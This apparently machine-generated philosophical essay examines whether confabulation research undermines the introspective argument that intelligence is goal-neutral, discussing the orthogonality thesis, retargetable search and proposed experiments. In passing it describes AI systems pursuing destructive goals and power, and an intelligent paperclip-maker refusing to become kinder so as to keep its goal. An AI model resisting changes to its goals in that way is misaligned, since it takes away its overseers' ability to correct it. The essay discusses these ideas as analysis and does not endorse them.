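Suppose a voter rejects a policy, a researcher secretly reverses her answer, and she then argues for the policy. If she was only being cooperative, she has not committed herself to anything. If she was sincere, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* that she may still oppose the policy and be wrong about her own view, or she may have come to support it, and know that she does, without noticing that she has changed her mind.

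In a summary of their paper, published on Imperfect Cognitions (2020), they argue that many cases of choice blindness are changes of this second sort. They think these cases threaten people's stability and coherence as agents more than their knowledge of what they currently choose. The studies in which preferences followed the swap would fit this reading, but the evidence for such shifts is disputed. Even a participant who has changed her mind is wrong if she says her new reasons explain her original answer.

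On the commitment view, the voter might now have authority over her opinion even though a trick produced it. People form many opinions by accident, for example because of who sat next to them at dinner, and can still come to hold them for good reasons. But the voter may be defending the policy partly because she mistakenly thinks she has already endorsed it.

One way to find out is to tell her about the reversal and ask what she thinks now. If her arguments for the policy still persuade her, she has a reason to keep her new opinion, but if she was only trying to be consistent, she no longer has one. Until someone tells her, she may know what she thinks and still be badly mistaken about why she thinks it. Whoever controls the feedback can therefore influence what she commits herself to, and she would still feel that she had made up her own mind.

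### Costs and benefits of confabulating

Bortolotti thinks that people who confabulate still know what they chose and what they prefer. In her view, people can know their preferences without knowing what caused them, and even if those preferences don't guide their later choices. A shopper who says she likes soft stockings may buy rougher ones next time because her tastes have changed, not because she was wrong about them before.

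On her account, people go wrong by making an ungrounded claim about causes, and the mistake does more harm if they then form other beliefs to fit it. The company director underrates Arya as well as misreporting why she hired Tim. Freya's mistake does less harm because her nightgown really was softer, so she forms no false belief about it.

Bortolotti also sees benefits in giving reasons. It supports a sense of competence, and research she cites suggests that people with this sense are more likely to persist with their goals and achieve them. Explanations help people fit a puzzling choice into a coherent picture of what they value. In one study, graduates who played down how much their job preferences had shifted were more likely to feel good about their prospects and to receive desirable offers. Finally, giving a reason lets other people question it, which may lead the speaker to reconsider.

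Bortolotti doesn't claim that these benefits cancel the costs. A correct explanation would represent the world better, but "I must have picked these because they were on the right" would do little to make a shopper feel competent. The correct explanation is also often unavailable at the time. She suggests that if schools taught children about hidden influences on choice, they should look for other ways to support children's sense of themselves as agents. Murphy-Hollies (2024), in *Confabulating Well*, also defends confabulation as more than a failure to track evidence.

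The case for these benefits is partly indirect, because much of the research concerns confidence and consistency in general, and a graduate may feel sure of her preferences without having invented reasons for them. Bortolotti considers the worry that other people will stop trusting a confabulator, and replies that everyday confabulations usually sound plausible. But this weakens the argument from conversation, because listeners have little reason to challenge an explanation they find plausible. The director's colleagues would have to compare the two CVs to notice her mistake. Confabulation can also benefit one person and harm another, since the director keeps her good opinion of herself while Arya loses the job.

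### What each view leaves intact

On Carruthers's view, people can discover only by interpreting evidence what caused their choices, what they believed or intended, and what they take to justify their choices. Their interpretations may often be right. He holds that people do have direct knowledge of their sensations and of current feelings such as wanting something.

Sandis accepts that people often don't know what made a consideration appeal to them. He thinks they usually know which consideration they acted on, although they may later forget it or invent one where there was none.

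On Moran's view, people have authority over what they now believe and count as a good reason, because these things are up to them. McGeer and later writers make this authority depend partly on whether people act in line with what they say. Neither version gives people authority over what caused an earlier choice.

Bortolotti holds that people generally know what they have chosen and what they prefer, even when they confabulate about why. Their justifications may rest on false beliefs, such as that one of several identical pairs of stockings is the softest.

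## What felt reasoning can show about goal-neutral intelligence

A woman who plans a wedding, disputes a parking fine and looks for a cheaper flat in one day may feel that she used the same ability for all three. Each time, she thought about what she wanted, what stood in the way and what to do first. She would expect to plan in the same way if someone paid her enough to pile up bricks in a field. She might conclude that intelligence is neutral between goals, and that a mind much cleverer than hers could serve any goal.

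Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence care whether this conclusion is true, because a very capable system with a worthless or destructive goal would be dangerous. The woman's evidence for it is her impression of her own mind. She is describing how she makes all her choices, while the people in the experiments were naming the cause of a single choice.

### Three claims about intelligence and goals

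Her conclusion is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what kinds of agent are possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which doesn't require sensible aims. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says the man could still be an excellent planner.

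Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal.

Claims about retargetable general-purpose search are claims about the structure of a mind. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) describes this kind of search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. A route-finding program is a simple case. A user can enter Los Angeles and Seattle, or a different pair of cities, and the program follows the same procedure. It can also call itself to solve part of the problem, such as finding a route from Los Angeles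 to Sacramento first. Wentworth calls such a process retargetable because the goal is an input that can be replaced.

Saying that human minds contain a process like this is a further claim. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, takes this for granted, referring in passing to general-purpose search "of the kind that humans possess". In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith says more tentatively that people have "some kind of 'repurposable instrumental reasoning engine'".

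The orthogonality thesis could be true even if no mind contained a retargetable search. Two chess programs might both be highly skilled, one with every part designed for winning and the other with every part designed for losing, though neither could take on the other's goal. Humans might also have a retargetable search while other intelligent minds work differently. So a person who correctly observed a retargetable search in herself would have learned about one kind of mind, and would need further premises to draw a conclusion about all minds.

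### The argument from felt access

With those premises added, her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. It seems to me that one reasoner serves whatever goal I adopt.
2. Impressions of this kind are reliable.
3. So humans have a goal-neutral reasoner, which works in the same way whichever goal it is given.
4. Humans are our example of general intelligence.
5. So general intelligence is goal-neutral.

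This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed here puts its steps together or claims that such impressions are reliable, though the argument fails without that premise.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to stating the opening premise in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference entry he edited with others. He asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip we make. He says that we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and we wouldn't forget to eat in the meantime. A reader may well check this by imagining the task and noticing that planning it feels ordinary. But the claim is about what people could do, and Yudkowsky could defend it by pointing to the odd things people already do for money.

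Wentworth, too, bases his claim about humans on what they do. The premise that humans are our example of general intelligence appears in the article *General Purpose Intelligence*, where the philosopher Stuart Armstrong writes that "human minds remain our only real model of general intelligence". But Armstrong uses the point for a different purpose. He expects designers to imitate human minds, and infers that they could probably build an AI with any goal that some human has had.

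### Whether it seems that way to everyone

Some people who look inward don't find a single reasoner. In *social agency*, an essay written in January 2023 and published in 2026, Elias Schmied describes trying to notice what happens whenever he has an impulse that looks like long-term planning. He reports finding a collection of "superficial, distinct, socially learned behavioral patterns". As one example, he discusses another researcher, Steven Byrnes, who described planning to order a Swedish princess cake well in advance. Byrnes presents this as the brain using its model of the world to look ahead. Schmied thinks Byrnes just learned from other people to order food early. Schmied says that he has enjoyed plenty of cake, but that it has never occurred to him to order any a week ahead.

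Schmied thinks the same is true of more serious plans. Teenagers about to finish school start looking at colleges, and an onlooker could describe them as pursuing their long-term goals. Schmied says they do it because it is normal, or because the kind of person they want to be would do it. He thinks people seem to be planners because cultures have passed on the habits that happened to work.

Schmied calls the essay a rough sketch and says that he knows little about the relevant fields. He accepts that people's ability to learn new tasks is probably general, and denies only that their long-term planning comes from one general process. This still conflicts with the view of the woman in the example, so unless their minds work very differently, at least one of them has a mistaken impression of how people plan. Each may also be seeing what they already believe, since Schmied described his own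 planning while presenting a new theory of planning, and the woman may have absorbed the common idea that reason is a tool.

### Knowing the steps of a plan

Research on confabulation gives us a reason to doubt that our impressions of our own reasoning are reliable. Some participants in the choice-blindness experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, but others apparently gave fluent, confident reasons that had played no part in their choice. A strong feeling that we know how we reasoned is therefore not enough to show that we do.

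However, those studies mostly concern small choices that people explained afterwards. Planning a wedding takes months and involves writing lists and talking problems over. People who think aloud can often report explicit steps like these, and the participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew fairly well what had mattered to them when they chose a home. The woman may be right that she booked the hall before the caterer because halls fill up sooner. We shouldn't dismiss everything she says about her planning because shoppers were wrong about stockings.

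A person could know every step of her plan without knowing whether one mechanism or many produced them. Wentworth describes someone planning a trip to buy groceries. Her calendar is tight, so she looks for a free hour first. There are shops everywhere, so she leaves the choice of shop until later. Then she remembers the frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day, when she will be going straight home. She could probably tell us all this if we asked. But Wentworth thinks such reasoning happens mostly below awareness, and her account wouldn't show whether the process that found the free hour would also find one for a very different goal, such as a burglary. She might have a single planner that handles any errand, or one set of habits for shopping and another for seeing friends.

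She may reply that her plans for shopping and for seeing friends follow the same pattern, since both start from the calendar. Wentworth's own account offers another explanation, because he points out that useful rules of thumb tend to depend much more on a person's circumstances than on her goal. Anyone short of time does well to look for a free hour first, whether she wants to exercise, hold a meeting or go to the cinema. A dozen separate habits adapted to the same busy life would therefore come to resemble one another, and she would notice the resemblance whether or not a single reasoner produced her plans.

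Many mechanisms might also feel like one because people put most of their plans into words, using the same inner voice. If Carruthers is right that we learn what we think by interpreting inner speech and images, this shared voice would encourage us to credit everything to one thinker. A process like Gazzaniga's interpreter, if healthy people have one, would do the same by fitting whatever they did into a single story. The argument is weak even if both theories are false, because a mind made of many parts could easily give its owner the impression of having one reasoner.

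### How much the impression is worth

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that she has a goal-neutral reasoner and that she has many mechanisms, each tied to particular goals, plus a narrator that makes them seem unified. If she had a goal-neutral reasoner, she would very probably feel that she did, so we can set the probability of the impression at 0.95. If she had many mechanisms and a narrator, she would probably have the same feeling, so we can set it at 0.85. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either of them. Because the starting odds are even, the probability that she has a goal-neutral reasoner, given her impression, is

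0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

The impression has moved her from 50% to about 53%. It counts only slightly in favour of the goal-neutral reasoner, since she would most likely have had it in either case.

The result depends mainly on the 0.85. If only 30% of minds with many mechanisms gave the impression of a single reasoner, the same calculation would give 76%, and introspection would be quite good evidence. Someone who wants to defend the argument from felt access should therefore try to show that minds with many mechanisms would usually feel divided. Split-brain patients are a discouraging example, because they generally seem to feel and behave like one person.

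Asking more people would not help much, because their reports would not be independent evidence. Whatever makes a divided mind feel unified in one person would probably do the same in others.

On the same figures, the opposite impression would be more informative. If someone looked for a single reasoner, the probability that she would not find one is 0.05 if she had a goal-neutral reasoner and 0.15 if she did not. Not finding one would therefore lower her estimate that she had a goal-neutral reasoner from 50% to 25%. Schmied's report could outweigh those of many people who feel unified, but only if people who lack the feeling lack it because of how their minds work. A person who has just adopted a theory that planning consists of many habits may find many habits for that reason alone.

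### What people do with unfamiliar goals

Wentworth begins his case with a man called Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle neighbours' complaints at a party, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. Wentworth, who uses that website, says that Benito did a decent job even though he did most of these things only once. Wentworth concludes that people given fairly arbitrary goals will work out how to achieve them.

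Performance like this is better evidence than a feeling, because a mind made of goal-tied mechanisms would be less likely to manage it. Suppose that people would succeed at a wide range of unfamiliar goals with probability 0.9 if they had a goal-neutral reasoner and 0.3 if they did not. From even odds, their success raises the probability of a goal-neutral reasoner to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

If we then added the woman's impression and treated it as independent of the behaviour, the figure would rise only to 77%. Someone who has watched others take on new tasks therefore has little left to learn from how her own planning feels.

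The 0.3 is also illustrative, and a sceptic could argue for a higher figure. Benito's tasks were less varied than they look, because many required dealing with people, which everybody practises from childhood. They were also all part of his job. He may have wanted to keep that job, or to help the people it served, so his success does not show that his deepest motives could be replaced with others.

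Wentworth discussed this in the comments on an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which proposes making an AI safe by finding its search process and giving it a better target. A commenter doubted that anyone could easily do this to an adult human, even with the tools to read and edit a brain. Wentworth expected that it would basically work, though the result would be "something quite different from a human", single-mindedly pursuing one target. He thought people clearly have a retargetable search process somewhere, since we give them new tasks all the time. But he added that most people don't really use it most of the time, and rely instead on stored solutions.

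Another commenter gave a reason to doubt that any efficient mind would be fully retargetable. Stockfish, a leading chess program, combines a search through possible moves with specialised methods for judging which positions lead to a win. Someone could redirect the search towards having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, but the methods for judging positions would then be little help, and the program's stored table of endgames would be useless. The commenter thought that people also find some goals much harder to pursue than others, and are better at seeking status, for instance, than at building large cubes of iron.

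Doing better with familiar goals does not show that people lack a general planner, because a general planner would also have more stored solutions and relevant knowledge for those goals. Wentworth thinks such a planner could also invent rules of thumb for new problems by ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that is left, and using the answer as a guide. In a maze, for example, someone can ignore the walls to see the straight-line distance to the exit, and then try the passages that reduce it.

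In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith contrasts "clean" minds, which divide neatly into a goal and an engine for pursuing it, with "messy" ones, in which goals, beliefs and abilities emerge from a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle, and he may be right. If so, the two hypotheses in the calculation leave out the most likely possibility, that people have a flexible planner that works better for some goals than for others. This mixed system might also feel, to someone who has it, like a single reasoner that can serve any goal.

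### From humans to intelligence in general

If humans do have a goal-neutral reasoner, that one example is enough to prove that a generally intelligent mind *can* be goal-neutral. But it is weak evidence that every such mind is goal-neutral, or that intelligence itself is, because humans are only one species.

The number of people in the species hardly enlarges our sample of minds. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose minds may seem utterly different, are close neighbours in that space, with almost identical brains. Bostrom uses the example to warn against assuming that artificial minds will have human motives. The example is an equally good reason not to assume that their reasoning will have the same structure as ours.

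*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that even human intelligence is not goal-neutral. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". On this view, stories about a superintelligent AI turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic because they rely on the orthogonality thesis, which assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

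If this is right, the woman's reasoning is less neutral than it seems to her, because her needs have shaped what she notices and what she finds easy to learn. But an ability can serve purposes unrelated to its origin, as when people use abilities that evolved for finding food and mates to prove theorems or collect stamps. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist in principle, so a fact about evolved minds is not enough to refute it. The objection is stronger against the claim that the minds we actually build will combine any goal with any ability equally easily.

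Adopting a goal is also different from wanting something for its own sake. A person who makes paperclips for money still wants the money, or what it will buy. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as we would if we were paid. He acknowledges that this would be false if such a desire required a defect that also limited the agent's intelligence, such as an inability to see how pointless paperclips are. He does not think such a defect is necessary, but noticing how it feels to plan for a reward cannot settle the matter. Even if the woman's impression is accurate, it covers only the goals she adopts to get what she already wants.

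### Arguments that do not rely on introspection

Someone who learns that her thermometer is broken loses her evidence about the temperature, but she gains no reason to think the reading is too high or too low. The research on confabulation affects the argument from felt access in the same way. It weakens the support that people's sense of their own reasoning gives to the idea that they have a goal-neutral reasoner, but it is not evidence that they lack one.

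It also doesn't affect the main arguments for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given as well as any agent can. The signal can be based on any goal whose success we can measure. No real computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which a being with AIXI's resources and some strange goal designs an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal as well as possible. He argues that denying the thesis for some goal means claiming that neither this designer nor a human society with a million years to try could build such an agent.

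These claims do sound implausible, but Armstrong limits his thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for an agent to use. He also says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. One of his arguments may rely on introspection. Armstrong says that people who deny the thesis must also hold that a highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal in question, and that this runs counter to everything we know about human nature. His argument holds if that knowledge comes from watching societies pursue strange projects, but if it comes from how capable we feel when we imagine trying, the doubts about our sense of our own reasoning apply here too.

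Two of Yudkowsky's other arguments do not depend on how anyone's reasoning feels. The first depends on the number of possible minds. If we could describe each mind with a million binary digits, there would be 2^1,000,000 of them, and a claim that no mind has some property would have that many chances to be false. He admits that this works for any property, so it offers no special insight into goals. The second concerns whether a strange goal would last. Gandhi, who does not want people to be killed, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, an intelligent paperclip-maker would refuse to become kinder if it foresaw that this would lead to fewer paperclips.

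People can also draw practical conclusions from a much weaker claim than goal-neutrality. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to make the modest point that a system can be good at means-ends reasoning without caring about human welfare or being averse to power. This could be true even if intelligence and goals were connected in many ways, as long as those connections didn't reliably produce the goals we want.

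### Experiments on assigned goals

Researchers could test the claim about humans more directly by assigning people goals. One experiment would use a newly invented board game, so that nobody already knew any solutions. Half the participants would learn to play to win, and the other half would learn to play for some unusual result, such as the large number of pawns in the Stockfish commenter's example. After some practice, the experimenter would switch the first group to the unusual goal without further training, and compare them with people who had never played and with those who had practised for that result all along.

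If the participants had a goal-neutral reasoner, what they had learned about the game itself should carry over to the new goal. They would still need new rules of thumb, but should find them quickly. If their skill were tied to winning, they would start almost from scratch. Many participants would probably fall between the two, and the drop in their performance would roughly measure how far their planning depended on the original goal.

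The choice of goals would matter. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because they cannot easily specify what the goal is. A player who wins a tennis match may have been trying just to win, or to win by a certain margin or within a certain time. An experimenter who assigns the goals avoids part of this problem, but has to choose goals that call for different moves. Otherwise someone could appear to have switched goals while still playing to win.

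In a comment under Wentworth's post, Nathan Helm-Burger proposes another test, which is to check whether a problem-solver can invent new rules of thumb or only reuses a few old ones. Experimenters could test this in people by putting them in an environment where their usual rules fail. For example, participants who normally begin by looking for a free hour could plan in a game where time is unlimited but every journey is expensive. Those with a general planner should soon start organising their plans around journeys, whatever goal they were given. Those with a set of learned habits would be slower, and might adapt for one goal but not another.

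Comparing familiar and strange goals that pose the same problem would also help. Participants could plan deliveries of food to hungry families or of iron cubes to an empty field, with the same maps, costs, deadlines and payment for success. If they planned the food deliveries much better, the experimenter would have to find out whether they tried harder because they cared more, or whether the familiar goal let them use a better method.

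These experiments do not require participants to know how their own minds work, but a researcher could also use them to test the impression of a single reasoner. Some participants would learn two quite different methods, one for each goal, and others would learn a single method for both. The researcher would confirm from their moves which methods they were using, much as Morris and colleagues worked out how people chose homes, and then ask whether they had reasoned the same way both times. If people who had used two methods said yes almost as often as people who had used one, the feeling of a single reasoner would be nearly worthless as evidence. If they usually noticed the difference, a figure as high as 0.85 would be hard to defend. The answers would test how well people detect such differences but would not settle how many mechanisms they have, because one general planner could have learned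 both methods.
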